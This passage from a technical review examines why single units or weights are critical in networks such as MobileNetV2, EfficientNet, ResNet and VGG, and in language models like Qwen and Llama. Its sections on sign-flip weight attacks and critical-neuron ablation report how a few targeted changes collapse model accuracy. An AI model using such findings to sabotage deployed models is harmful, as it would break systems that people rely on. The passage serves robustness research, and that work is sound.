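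Depthwise filters and compressing layers don't make every network fragile to this attack. Like MobileNetV2, ConvNeXt-Base has depthwise filters and blocks that expand their channels and then compress them, but it loses only 5.3% of its accuracy after two flips chosen by size. Its depthwise filters have 49 weights each, and its narrowest layers have 128 channels, compared with 16 in MobileNetV2.

The ResNet-50 result depends almost entirely on how the attacker chooses the weight. The network loses 6.7% of its accuracy after one flip when the weight is chosen by size, and 99.4% when it is chosen with the gradient. A low number in the table may therefore mean only that the method missed the critical weight. For ViT-B/16, choosing by size did far more damage than using the gradient, although the starting accuracies differed slightly between the two tests, which may have used different trained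 copies of the model.

Training may matter as much as design. This ResNet-50 is more accurate than the deeper ResNet-101 (77.4%) and ResNet-152, so it probably had a different training recipe. It is also the only one of the study's five ResNets that a single flip ruins. Galil and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-50 inside the object detector Mask R-CNN. One flip chosen by size reduced the detector's average precision for boxes from 0.38 to 0.01, far more damage than the same method did to the ResNet-50 classifier.

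Some of the published figures contradict each other. For ResNet-50 after eight flips chosen by size, the full results give a loss of 40.8%, but a comparison with earlier attacks gives 99.7%. The difference between ResNet-50 and VGG16 under that method is therefore uncertain.

The study gives stronger support to two other findings from 2021, that critical parts are rare and tend to be near the input. For many of the networks, flipping as many as 100,000 random signs did not consistently reduce accuracy. In ShuffleNetV2, one targeted flip in the first ten layers removed 93.9% of the accuracy, while one in the last ten removed 0.01%.

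### EfficientNet from B0 to B7

Galil and colleagues also tested the whole EfficientNet series, so their results are relevant to compound scaling, which the 2021 study did not test. The table again gives the percentage of accuracy destroyed, with means over attacks of one to ten flips.

| Network | 1 flip, by size | 10 flips, by size | Mean, by size | 1 flip, with gradient | 10 flips, with gradient | Mean, with gradient |
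|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 23.0 | 95.8 | 71.2 | 17.6 | 99.9 | 84.2 |
| B1 | 5.0 | 99.3 | 69.1 | 1.8 | 66.2 | 37.9 |
| B2 | 0.0 | 97.1 | 56.7 | 6.7 | 99.9 | 89.6 |
| B3 | 32.9 | 98.6 | 82.4 | 2.1 | 96.6 | 54.6 |
| B4 | 0.4 | 97.8 | 13.4 | 2.0 | 99.9 | 55.7 |
| B5 | 0.0 | 22.2 | 7.8 | 30.8 | 99.7 | 51.2 |
| B6 | 30.0 | 97.0 | 76.2 | 0.9 | 96.7 | 42.0 |
| B7 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 27.0 | 12.2 |

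Robustness doesn't rise or fall steadily with size. Galil and colleagues reach the same conclusion for five families of networks, including ResNet and EfficientNet. Of the eight EfficientNets, B7 is the most robust when the gradient is used to help choose which weights to flip, but B4, B5 and B6 all lose more than 96% of their accuracy after ten of these flips.

The size-only figures for B6 and B7 look rounded or estimated, because all 20 values, one for each number of flips, are multiples of half a percentage point, while the other networks' figures have irregular decimals. Without those two rows, B4 and B5 seem much more robust than the smaller networks, although B4's mean is low because one damaging combination comes late in the ranking. B4 loses only 9.4% after nine flips but 97.8% after ten.

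The gradient results are also erratic. B1 loses 99.7% of its accuracy after six flips but only 12.9% after seven. The seventh flip may have cancelled some of the damage, or the method may have selected a different set of weights. Galil and colleagues found very little variation when they repeated the gradient method with ten random inputs on five networks, which included B0 but not B1.

Other differences between the copies make any effect of scaling harder to see. B5 has a higher original accuracy (85.9%) than B6 (83.8%) and B7 (84.4%), so its training probably differed. B1 starts at 77.4% in one set of results and 80.4% in the other, which suggests that they used different trained copies. Both methods also search only the first ten layers. Compound scaling adds blocks to the early stages, so those ten layers reach less far into B7 than into B0.

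### Large weights and noise in large networks

Attacking the largest weights makes sense only if large weights are important. Chen, Yin and colleagues (*Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, 2026) tested this in ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and LeNet-5, a small plain network. They used CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, which has small pictures in 100 classes. They call each weight a neuron, so their results are about connections and don't directly measure the effect of removing a unit.

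In one experiment, weights were zeroed one at a time and ranked by the effect on accuracy. On CIFAR-10, only slightly more than a quarter of the top 10% in this ranking were also among the largest 10% of weights, compared with the tenth expected by chance. Size is therefore a weak guide to importance, which could help explain why the size-based attack missed the critical weight in ResNet-50.

Chen and colleagues warn that zeroing one weight in a large network changes accuracy by an amount close to noise, so their ranking is most reliable for LeNet-5. With 6,000 pictures in each test set, accuracy can change only in steps of 0.017 percentage points. ResNet-50 has more than 20 million weights, so a huge number of them must tie in the ranking.

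Changing many weights at once gives clearer results. On CIFAR-10, adding the same small amount to each of the largest 10% of weights lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points in ResNet-18 and 34 in ResNet-50. Adding it to a random 10% lowered accuracy by 6 and 8 points, respectively. Dividing the largest weights by a constant did even more damage, but Chen and colleagues note that division changes large weights more than small ones, so part of that effect comes from the method itself. They also set the size of the change separately for each network, so these figures can't show whether ResNet-18 is more fragile than ResNet-50.

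In another experiment, they zeroed the largest 10% of weights, kept them at zero and retrained the rest for 20 epochs (passes through the training images). Both ResNets stayed at about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is what guessing would achieve, while LeNet-5 stayed above that level. In the ResNets, the damage that retraining could not repair came mainly from a narrow band around the top 0.1% of weights.

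The ResNets' failure to do better than LeNet-5 is only weak evidence that shortcuts don't generally protect a network against damage, because the networks differ in much more than their shortcuts and the damage was far greater than the loss of one unit. Chen and colleagues also caution that zeroing so many large weights may leave a network with too little capacity to relearn the task.

### Critical neurons in language models

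Transformer language models have shortcuts in every block. One part of each block expands its input into many more channels, and a layer called `down_proj` compresses the result to the original width before the block adds it to the running sum. MobileNetV2's projection layer does a similar job, although the compressed signal in a language model still has hundreds or thousands of channels.

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for critical neurons in 21 such models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They added noise to the input and ranked neurons by how much each one's output changed. Then they set neurons to zero, starting at the top of the ranking, until the model's perplexity rose at least tenfold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A value of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely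 words.

The search needed between 3 and 45 neurons, depending on the model. Zeroing three of the more than 1.1 billion neurons in Qwen2.5-72B raised its perplexity from 10.2 to about 22,400. The model then scored zero on all seven benchmarks that Qin and colleagues used, which included mathematics, programming and factual questions.

Most of the critical neurons were in `down_proj` layers near the beginning or end of the model. Neurons in the expanding layers mattered much less. Zeroing the 1,000 highest-ranked of these in Llama-3.2-1B raised perplexity from 17.9 to 307, while zeroing the model's four critical neurons raised it to about 1.6 million. This agrees with the 2021 finding that critical units cluster in layers that compress many channels into fewer.

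Removing single neurons from Llama-3.2-1B had a different effect from removing single units from MobileNetV2. Zeroing any one of Llama's four critical neurons raised perplexity to at most 18.5, and zeroing any three raised it to between 22.7 and 24.9. The model collapsed only when all four were zeroed. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B still gave "Paris" a probability of 0.46 as the capital of France after losing two of its three critical neurons. Removing the third lowered the probability to 0.000005.

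These neurons seem to compensate for one another when some are removed. The 2021 study removed units one at a time, so it could not rule out the same redundancy in VGG16 and ResNet50V2. However, zeroing can exaggerate the damage in a transformer, so replacing the neurons with their mean outputs might cause a smaller collapse.

Galil and colleagues found a similar weak point by flipping the signs of weights. Two flips, both in down-projection layers near the input, reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on 50 mathematics problems from 78% to zero. After 27 random flips in the first five blocks, the model still scored 70%. The smaller Qwen3-4B lost 2.3% of its accuracy after 30 flips in its first five blocks, where the weights were chosen by size. When the gradient method could choose from all layers, four flips removed 95.3% of its accuracy.

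As with EfficientNet, larger models are not consistently more robust. Qin and colleagues had to remove 3, 11, 5, 10, 4, 45 and 3 neurons from the Qwen2.5 models, listed in order of size from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

Models of the same size can differ even more. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2026) tested two models that process images and text. LLaVA-1.5-7B collapsed after losing four neurons, while InstructBLIP-7B collapsed only after losing a few thousand. Both use a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Vicuna, and in both the critical neurons were mostly in Vicuna's down-projection layers. The layer design may therefore help predict where the critical neurons are, but it doesn't determine how many a model can lose before it collapses.

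## Whether the connections cause the difference

The most critical units in MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0 are in early projection layers. Most of those layers have no shortcut around them, and they are also very narrow. Either property could explain why losing one unit does so much damage, and the 2021 comparison can't separate their effects. The layer tables and a few experiments on related networks suggest that narrowness is the more likely explanation, but no known study has tested the two properties separately.

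### How far one removal spreads

If a layer of VGG16 has $C$ channels, removing one unit takes away $1/C$ of the input to every filter in the next layer.

In MobileNetV2, the number of units that a removal directly affects depends on the layer. Each of the 24 channels that leave `block_2` feeds all 144 expansion units of `block_3`, so removing one channel affects them all. Removing an expansion unit deprives only one depthwise filter of its whole input, and that filter's output is just one of the 144 that each projection unit adds up. EfficientNet-B0 works the same way, apart from the effect of its gate.

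The share of inputs lost understates the disturbance. Suppose the $C$ channels vary independently and contribute equally to a filter's sum. If each contribution has a standard deviation of $s$, the whole sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{C}\,s$. Fixing one channel at its mean typically changes the sum by about $s$, which as a fraction of its normal variation is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{C}\,s} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{C}}$$

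| Layer that loses a unit | Units in the layer | Filters affected next | Inputs each one loses | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, first layer | 64 | 64 | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| VGG16, `block5_conv1` | 512 | 512 | 0.2% | 4.4% |
| ResNet50V2, `conv2_block1_1_conv` | 64 | 64 | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0, first projection layer | 16 | 96 | 6.3% | 25% |
| MobileNetV2, projection layer of `block_2` | 24 | 144 | 4.2% | 20% |
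| MobileNetV2, depthwise layer of `block_2` | 144 | 24 | 0.7% | 8.3% |

In this rough model, losing a unit from MobileNetV2's first projection layer disturbs the next layer only twice as much as losing one from VGG16's first layer. That could still lead to layer averages that differ by a factor of about twenty, because a prediction changes only when the disturbance at the output exceeds the gap between the top two classes, and this threshold can magnify small differences. If the disturbance follows a normal distribution and the gap is three standard deviations wide, 0.13% of pictures change class. If the disturbance doubles, the gap is 1.5 standard deviations wide and 6.7% of pictures change class, about fifty times as many.

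A shortcut gives some protection against losing a unit inside its own block, but none against losing one in an earlier block. A block with a shortcut returns $x + F(x)$, so if it loses the unit that computes one channel of $F(x)$, that channel of the output still contains the value from $x$. If an earlier block loses the unit that produced that channel of $x$, the shortcut carries the damage forward, and $F$ also receives a damaged input.

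### The argument from many paths

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, gave a more general reason to expect shortcuts to make a network robust. They wrote out the output of a residual network as a nested sum. For two blocks $f_1$ and $f_2$ with input $y_0$, it is

$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)$$

With two blocks, the signal can pass through both, through either one alone, or through neither, which makes four paths. Each further block doubles the number, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$ paths. Deleting one block closes only the half of the paths that go through it. In a plain network, the signal has to pass through every layer, so deleting one layer breaks the only path.

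They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a residual network of 110 layers, arranged in 54 blocks, and a VGG network of 15 layers. They gave every layer of the VGG network 128 channels so that they could remove any layer without a mismatch in width. Deleting any one of its layers reduced accuracy to chance. Deleting one block from the residual network usually made no noticeable difference, but deleting a block that shrinks the height and width of the grids caused a modest loss. A 200-layer residual network on ImageNet gave similar results.

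Veit and colleagues then deleted several blocks at random. The intact residual network misclassified 6.1% of the pictures. The error rose to around 20% after ten deletions and was far higher after twenty. Ten deletions leave only $2^{-10}$ of the paths, or one in 1,024 (not one in about a million, the factor given in the paper), so most of the paths can't have been essential.

Their explanation is that training relies on short paths. Almost all of the gradient, the signal that tells training how to adjust the weights, came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of the total. The share of paths of length $x$ that survive the deletion of $d$ blocks out of $n$ is

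$$\binom{n-d}{x}\Big/\binom{n}{x}$$

When 10 of the 54 blocks are deleted ($n = 54$, $d = 10$), 34% of the paths that are 5 blocks long survive, compared with 1.5% of those with 17 blocks and 0.04% of those with 27, the average length. Deletion mainly destroys long paths, which contributed little to training. To check this, Veit and colleagues retrained the network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active for each batch of pictures, so that it trained mostly on short paths. Its error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the usual network's.

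These experiments are good evidence about removing a whole block but weaker evidence about removing one unit. When a layer is removed from a VGG network, the next layer receives channels it never trained on. The fifth channel of one layer has no particular correspondence to the fifth channel of the next, so the filters apply their weights to the wrong patterns. Removing one unit doesn't cause this mismatch, because the other 127 channels stay where they were.

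Veit and colleagues also point out that a plain network contains many paths if one counts individual neurons. Removing one unit from a 128-channel layer leaves 127 of 128 paths open, so by the same argument a plain network should tolerate losing a unit. That agrees with the stability reported for VGG16 in 2021.

However, the number of paths doesn't measure how much each one matters. In MobileNetV2's `block_2`, a signal can take 24 × 144 × 24 = 82,944 paths through the filters and 24 along the shortcut. The shortcut carries the whole input past the block, but by this count it would be almost irrelevant.

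A reviewer also noted, in comments published by the NeurIPS conference, that the expansion into separate paths is mathematically accurate only when the blocks are linear. For example, if a block subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with zero, an input of 1 + 1 gives 1, but two separate inputs of 1 give 0 each. The deletion results don't depend on the expansion, but interpreting them as a loss of independent paths does.

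Veit and colleagues also did not test removing the convolutions that some shortcuts contain, because they kept these in place when they deleted a block. This omission matters because one such layer contained most of ResNet50V2's critical units in the 2021 study. The two networks also differed greatly in depth, and a network with 54 blocks might depend less on any one of them even without shortcuts.

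*Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) supports the distinction between layers and units. A dead neuron is one whose output is zero for every input. Shortcuts let the signal go around a dead layer, so the layers after it don't automatically die too, though single neurons can still die.

### Critical units and missing shortcuts

If missing shortcuts make units critical, the critical units should be in blocks without a shortcut. MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0 have shortcuts only in blocks whose input and output have the same width and grid size. The layer table by Sandler and colleagues shows the widths in MobileNetV2, and *Towards an Effective and Efficient Deep Learning Model for COVID-19 Patterns Detection* (2020) reproduces the table for EfficientNet-B0. In both networks, every block has a shortcut except the first block of each new width.

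The table below compares how many projection units these blocks have in the 2021 top 20, leaving out widths with none. The match is an inference from layer names and layer tables, because Diviš and Hrúz did not analyse shortcuts this way.

| Network | Width | Top units in the first block (no shortcut) | Top units in later blocks (shortcut) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 16 | 6 of 16 | no such block |
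| MobileNetV2 | 24 | 2 of 24 | 7 of 24 |
| MobileNetV2 | 32 | 3 of 32 | 0 of 64 |
| MobileNetV2 | 64 | 1 of 64 | 0 of 192 |
| MobileNetV2 | 160 | 1 of 160 | 0 of 320 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 16 | 6 of 16 | no such block |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 24 | 6 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 40 | 7 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 80 | 1 of 80 | 0 of 160 |

EfficientNet-B0 fits the shortcut explanation. Its two blocks of width 24 are next to each other, but the one without a shortcut has six top units and the one with a shortcut has none. The blocks of width 40 show the same pattern.

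MobileNetV2 has the same two widths in the same place, but the pattern is reversed. `block_1`, which has no shortcut, contains two of the top 20 units. `block_2`, which has a shortcut, contains seven, including the two most critical in the network. Across the first four projection layers, 15% of the units without a shortcut are in the top 20 (11 of 72), compared with 29% of those with a shortcut (7 of 24).

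Given the wiring, removing a channel from `block_1` should do more harm than removing one from `block_2`. Each `block_1` channel feeds the expansion units of `block_2` and also travels along the shortcut, so losing one damages both parts of the sum, while losing a channel from the projection in `block_2` damages only one. Something other than the shortcut must therefore make the units in `block_2` so critical.

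VGG16 is a bigger problem for the shortcut explanation because it has no shortcuts, yet it was the most stable of the four networks. So a missing shortcut can't be enough to make a unit critical.

ResNet50V2 gives mixed evidence. Twelve of its top 20 units are in `conv2_block1_0_conv`, the convolution on the first shortcut. No direct connection bypasses this convolution, so the signal must pass through either it or the block beside it. In this respect, the layer resembles the projection layers without a shortcut in the other two networks.

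But the layer is also large, with 256 units. Its twelve top-20 units are 4.7% of them, the same share as in the block's first convolution, where three of the 64 units are in the top 20. The seven most critical units are all on the shortcut, however. The convolutions on the network's three later shortcuts, which are wider and further from the input, contain no top-20 units.

Even the perfect match in EfficientNet-B0 doesn't isolate the effect of shortcuts, because the first block of each width also comes earlier than the others, changes the number of channels, and often halves the height and width of the grids.

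### Other explanations for the critical units

Narrow layers explain more of the results than missing shortcuts do. The narrowest layers have 64 units in VGG16 and ResNet50V2, the more stable networks, and 16 in MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0. Width can also explain why a network without shortcuts is robust, but not why neighbouring blocks of equal width differ. Perhaps losing a single unit is serious only in a narrow layer, and shortcuts or training determine which narrow layers depend most on single units. Distance from the input is hard to rule out as an alternative explanation, because the layers in both networks become wider with depth.

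The lack of a ReLU after projection layers could also matter. A ReLU sets many of a channel's values to zero, and removing the channel changes nothing where its value was already zero. A projection channel is rarely zero, so removing it changes the signal on almost every picture. But ResNet50V2 has 15,104 units in layers that end a block without a ReLU, and only one of them is in its top 20, so the lack of a ReLU is not enough by itself to make units critical. Those layers are all at least 256 units wide, so the lack of a ReLU could still make units critical in narrower layers.

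EfficientNet's gate isn't necessary for the effect, since MobileNetV2 has no gate but has critical units in similar places. All of EfficientNet-B0's top units come after the gate in their own block, so removing one can't change that block's multipliers, although it can change the gates in later blocks.

Model size is harder to rule out. The two stable networks have far more weights than the two fragile ones, and four networks are too few to separate the effect of size from that of width. Robustness did not increase steadily with size in the sign-flip results for B0 to B7, but flipping the sign of a weight is a different kind of damage from removing a unit.

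The removal method can leave a large constant in a projection channel, which could also explain why `block_2` did worse than `block_1`. If the stored batch-normalization means are larger relative to the standard deviations in `block_2` than in `block_1`, zeroing its filters would leave larger constants. Comparing this ratio for the 48 units of the two blocks would show whether this is plausible.

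### The same wiring with different training

Training can change which parts of a network are critical even when the wiring stays the same. Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, compared fifty models with the same ResNet-50 architecture, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. Some were trained on altered or adversarial images, some learned partly without labels, and some followed newer training recipes that combine many small improvements.

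Gavrikov and colleagues damaged each model one layer at a time by replacing the layer's weights with random values like those used at the start of training. They left batch normalization unchanged. They measured a layer's criticality as the cosine distance between the model's output probabilities before and after the change, averaged over 10,000 validation images and three random trials.

Every layer was important in at least one of the fifty models. One 3×3 layer late in the third stage had an average criticality of 36%, but its criticality was 95% in a model trained with PixMix, a method that alters the training pictures. Newer training recipes made early layers more critical and later ones less critical, as did most methods that learn without labels. Adversarial training raised the average criticality of all layers in proportion to the strength of the attacks.

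The fifty models show that a network's connections alone don't determine where it is fragile. This matters for the 2021 comparison because its four networks date from 2014 to 2019 and didn't share a training recipe. If a newer recipe makes early layers more critical in ResNet-50, the recipe could also explain part of the early criticality in EfficientNet-B0.

They also show that wiring has some influence. The first convolution, the final classification layer and the convolution on the first stage's shortcut (`conv2_block1_0_conv` in ResNet50V2) were critical in every model. The first convolution inside each stage (`conv2_block1_1_conv` in ResNet50V2's first stage) was critical in most models. These two `conv2_block1` layers contain 15 of ResNet50V2's top 20 units, so their prominence in 2021 was probably not an accident of one training run.

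However, the result for the shortcut layer comes from replacing all its weights. This scrambles 256 channels that every later block in the stage uses, so severe damage is unsurprising. It doesn't show that losing one of the 256 units would be serious. The measurements were also noisy for a few layers in some models, with standard errors of up to 45%.

Training might also explain why EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV2 differ at the second block of width 24. According to a comment in the EfficientNet code from MONAI, a medical imaging library, combining shortcuts with random dropping during training produces *stochastic depth*, a method that skips random blocks. Training can skip a block only if a shortcut carries the signal past it, so blocks with shortcuts are the only ones the network is trained to work without. If the published B0 was trained this way, that could be why its critical units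 are all in blocks without shortcuts.

The effect may be too small to account for the whole pattern. Stochastic depth, as usually configured, rarely skips early blocks. When Veit and colleagues trained a residual network with it and repeated their deletions of single blocks, resilience improved only slightly. The main change was a smaller loss when they deleted blocks that shrink the grids.

*The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) argues that residual networks behave like an ensemble whose effective depth changes during training, mostly through the scale factors in batch normalization. Training could therefore also cause two networks with identical shortcuts to rely on their blocks to different degrees.

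### Experiments that change one feature

A more direct way to find the cause is to change one feature of a network, retrain it and compare the two versions. No known study has done this and then removed single units, but several have tested part of the question.

The strongest evidence that width matters comes from Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*. They reduced the last layer before the classifier in ResNet50 in steps, from the usual 2,048 units to 8, and retrained the network at each width. They kept a random subset of the layer's units, trained a new linear classifier on them, and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier that used the whole layer.

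With 2,048 units, a random 20% of them was enough to come within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10. This redundancy gradually disappeared as the layer became narrower, and with eight units the classifier needed more than 90% of them. Since the rest of the design stayed the same, the experiment shows that width can cause redundancy.

Their comparison of different architectures is consistent with this. To keep 90% of the full layer's performance on CIFAR-10, VGG16 needed about 205 of its 4,096 units, ResNet50 about 205 of 2,048, and ResNet18 about 102 of 512. The number needed varied far less than the width, so the wider layers could lose more units. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the number needed varied more, from about 256 in ResNet18 to 1,024 in ResNet50.

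The experiment changed a late layer, while the critical units in MobileNetV2 are early. The new classifier could also learn to compensate for the missing units, whereas the later layers stay fixed in a removal test. Random subsets are likely to miss a few unusually important units. A layer could therefore look redundant in this test and still contain a single point of failure.

Nanda and colleagues also trained nine more ResNet50 models, eight with different strengths of dropout and one with a penalty on similar activity in different units. Neither method changed redundancy much, but adversarial training increased it, so training can affect redundancy.

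In 2018, Sandler and colleagues compared versions of MobileNetV2 that differed in where the shortcuts were placed. Shortcuts between the narrow layers gave better accuracy than shortcuts between the wide expansion layers. They also compared versions with and without a non-linear step after the projection layer. They measured only accuracy, but removing single units from these networks would have shown how shortcut position and linear projection affect robustness.

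*N2NSkip* (2022) compared the usual shortcuts between layers with sparse, weighted connections between individual neurons, using VGG19 networks with the same number of nonzero weights. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the neuron-to-neuron connections gave significantly lower error, especially in networks 20 or 50 times smaller than the original. The form of a shortcut therefore affects how well a sparse network performs. But these networks were trained with the shortcuts in place, and the comparison doesn't show how much damage removing a single unit would then do.

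*ResiliNet* (2020) examines the loss of larger parts, in networks spread over several physical devices. Shortcuts between devices let the signal bypass a failed device. The study disconnected chosen shortcuts and kept every other setting the same. Some shortcuts mattered more than others, and choosing the right ones greatly improved average accuracy when failures were common. This is direct evidence that a shortcut can protect against the loss of everything it bypasses. However, each device holds a whole section of the network, so losing one is closer to the block deletions by Veit and colleagues than to the removal of a single unit.

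Adding a shortcut also changes how a network learns, which complicates such comparisons. *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities* (2017) argues that shortcuts speed up training partly by removing *singularities*, situations in which learning slows down. These arise when a unit stops contributing, when two units compute the same thing, or when one unit's output is a linear combination of others. The paper doesn't test this, but if shortcuts make these situations rarer, a residual network might have fewer duplicate units. Losing a single unit could then do more harm within a block, even though the shortcut could still carry the signal around it.

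Networks that differ only in their shortcuts can compute different kinds of function even before training. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) compared small networks with five hidden layers of four neurons each, with and without two shortcuts. It counted linear regions, the parts of the input space in which a network behaves as a single linear function. The networks with shortcuts had more regions, both with random, untrained weights and throughout training.

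### An experiment that would decide

An experiment has to vary both width and shortcuts in the same network to separate their effects. MobileNetV2 is a suitable starting point because its fragile layers are already known.

1. Build four versions. The first three projection layers have either their original 16, 24 and 24 units or 64 units each. Shortcuts go around both `block_1` and `block_2`, or around neither. The shortcut around `block_1` can average each 2×2 patch to match the smaller grid and fill any missing channels with zeros, so it needs no weights.

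2. Keep the original number of expansion units in every version. Widening the three layers then adds about 27,000 weights, less than 1% of the total, so a difference in robustness can't be due to model size. It does add almost half as much computation again, because the early grids are large. That cost may be why networks designed for phones have such narrow early layers.

3. Train every version five times from different random weights, with the same recipe and without stochastic depth. If the worst unit in each of the five runs of one version does more damage than the worst unit in any run of another version, chance alone would produce so clean a separation only once in 126 comparisons.

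4. Remove the units of the first four projection layers one at a time by mean replacement. Use the same pictures in all versions, and check that the intact networks have similar gaps between their top two scores before softmax. With 1,000 pictures, the 20 networks need about 3.2 million forward passes, a sixth of what the 2021 study required.

5. Repeat the test with zeroed weights, to measure how much of the fragility comes from the constants that batch normalization leaves behind.

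If narrow layers are the cause, both wide versions should be robust, with or without shortcuts. If missing shortcuts are the cause, adding them should help at both widths. If only the narrow version without shortcuts is fragile, the combination of the two is the cause. If the narrow versions are fragile only when the experimenter zeroes the weights, the removal method made the projection layers seem critical.

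The reverse experiment would be to insert a 16-unit layer after VGG16's first convolution and retrain the network. If single units in the new layer became critical, a narrow layer would be enough to make even the most stable of the four networks fragile. Further versions of MobileNetV2 with a ReLU after the projection, or with EfficientNet's gate, would test the remaining design features.

The effect of layer width can be tested without training new networks. Sandler and colleagues trained versions of MobileNetV2 with all widths multiplied by factors from 0.35 to 1.4, and trained copies of several are public. PyTorch rounds widths to multiples of eight, so the first projection layer has 8 units at the smallest setting and 24 at the largest. If narrowness matters, losing one unit should do less damage as the factor rises. All the other layers change width too, so model size could also explain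 that result.

An experimenter can also test each route separately inside one trained network. A channel from `block_1` goes both into the filters of `block_2` and along the shortcut. Replacing the channel with its mean on each route alone, and then on both, would show which route the damage comes through. This takes 72,000 forward passes for all 24 channels and 1,000 pictures.

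## Pruning and protecting units in each family

Pruning deletes many units at once, and the network is usually then trained further so that the remaining weights can adjust. Scores from removing one unit at a time can therefore underestimate the damage from pruning, because units that compensate for each other can each score low when removed alone. The scores can also overestimate the damage, because retraining could repair some of it.

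Pruning ratios are hard to compare because some studies count units while others count weights or computation. Removing half the units in every layer of a plain network also removes half the inputs to each remaining unit, which leaves only about a quarter of the weights. In *SPRUNN* (2026), for example, pruning 50% of the filters removed about 75% of both the weights and the computation.

### Sensitive layers in VGG and ResNet

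*Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (Li, Kadav and colleagues, 2016) ranked the filters in each layer by the sum of their absolute weights and deleted those with the smallest sums, because small weights tend to produce channels with weak activations. It first pruned one layer at a time to find which layers were sensitive to pruning, then pruned many layers together and retrained the network for a quarter of its original training time.

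Their VGG-16 had batch normalization and classified the small images of CIFAR-10. Any of its 512-unit layers could lose at least 60% of its units without affecting accuracy, and almost 90% with retraining. The first layer was more robust than the next few, whereas Cheney and colleagues had found AlexNet's first layer to be its most fragile. Li and colleagues suggest that a simple dataset like CIFAR-10 leaves the first layer with fewer useful filters. After losing 80% of its units, the first layer still has 12, more than the three colour channels it receives. The same cut leaves the second layer with 12 units for the 64 channels it receives, which may lose information. MobileNetV2's first projection layer also reduces the number of channels, from 32 to 16, but that network was trained with this reduction in place.

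Pruning in the residual networks was mostly limited to the first layer of each block, whose channels are not tied to the shortcut. Most of these layers were robust. The sensitive ones were close to where the number of channels changes, which is also where EfficientNet-B0 has its most critical units.

| Network and dataset | Computation removed | Error before | Error after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
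| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 34.2% | 6.75% | 6.60% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 27.6% | 6.96% | 6.94% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 38.6% | 6.47% | 6.70% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 24.2% | 26.77% | 27.83% |

These errors are slightly optimistic, because Li and colleagues report the best result reached at any point during retraining. Pruning the last layer of ResNet-34's blocks, together with the shortcut channels tied to it, was less efficient: it reduced computation by only 7.5% and raised the error by 0.75 percentage points.

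Which filters are pruned may matter less than these results suggest. In VGG-16, deleting the smallest filters did less harm than deleting random ones in most layers. But *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning* (2018) found no such advantage in ResNet-50. Pruning half the filters in 16 of its layers reduced accuracy from 74.5% to 68.3% when the filters were chosen at random, and to 67.7% when the smallest were chosen.

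### Whether compact networks lose more

In *C-SWAP*, Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad (2025) pruned several network families with one method and no retraining. Their program works from the last layer to the first. It cuts a unit's outgoing connections and records the relative change in the probability of the correct class. For each class, a statistical test checks whether the change is significant at the 5% level.

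A unit with no significant effect on any class is *neutral*. If the effect is significant for at least one class, the unit is *critical* when its removal lowers the probability on average and *detrimental* when its removal raises it. The program deletes neutral and detrimental units as it goes, so it tests each later unit in an already smaller network. It deletes critical units only at the end, if the network is still larger than the target size.

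The table shows the share of units in each category and a score for each of three ways of choosing what to delete. The score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of weights removed, so a higher score means accuracy held up better. ViT is a vision transformer.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Neutral | Detrimental | Critical | Score, C-SWAP | Score, smallest first | Score, random |
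|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.4 | 1% | 22% | 76% | 72.1 | 26.0 | 25.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 27% | 7% | 65% | 80.3 | 24.0 | 30.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.9 | 8% | 12% | 79% | 49.4 | 26.3 | 19.8 |
| ViT | 86 | 32% | 23% | 45% | 68.1 | 40.1 | 34.2 |

Pruning removed up to 50% of ResNet-18's weights without reducing its accuracy, but ResNet-18 classified CIFAR-10 images, while the other three networks classified images from ten ImageNet classes. The fairest comparison is therefore between ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2. As C-SWAP pruned more of each network, MobileNetV2 lost accuracy much sooner than ResNet-50, which Bauvin and colleagues attribute to MobileNetV2's compact design.

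The gap between ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 depends on the pruning method. Bauvin and colleagues applied nine methods to both networks, and MobileNetV2 scored higher with four of them. One of the four was removing the smallest weights first, where its lead was slight. One interpretation is that ResNet-50 has more units to spare, but only a careful method identifies them, while a crude method ruins both networks early.

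"Critical" also means much less here than it does for a single point of failure, because the test detects consistent effects even when they are tiny. With ten classes and independent tests at the 5% level, a unit with no effect still has a 40% chance ($1 - 0.95^{10}$) of passing at least one test. Bauvin and colleagues accept some false positives to avoid deleting units that matter for only one class.

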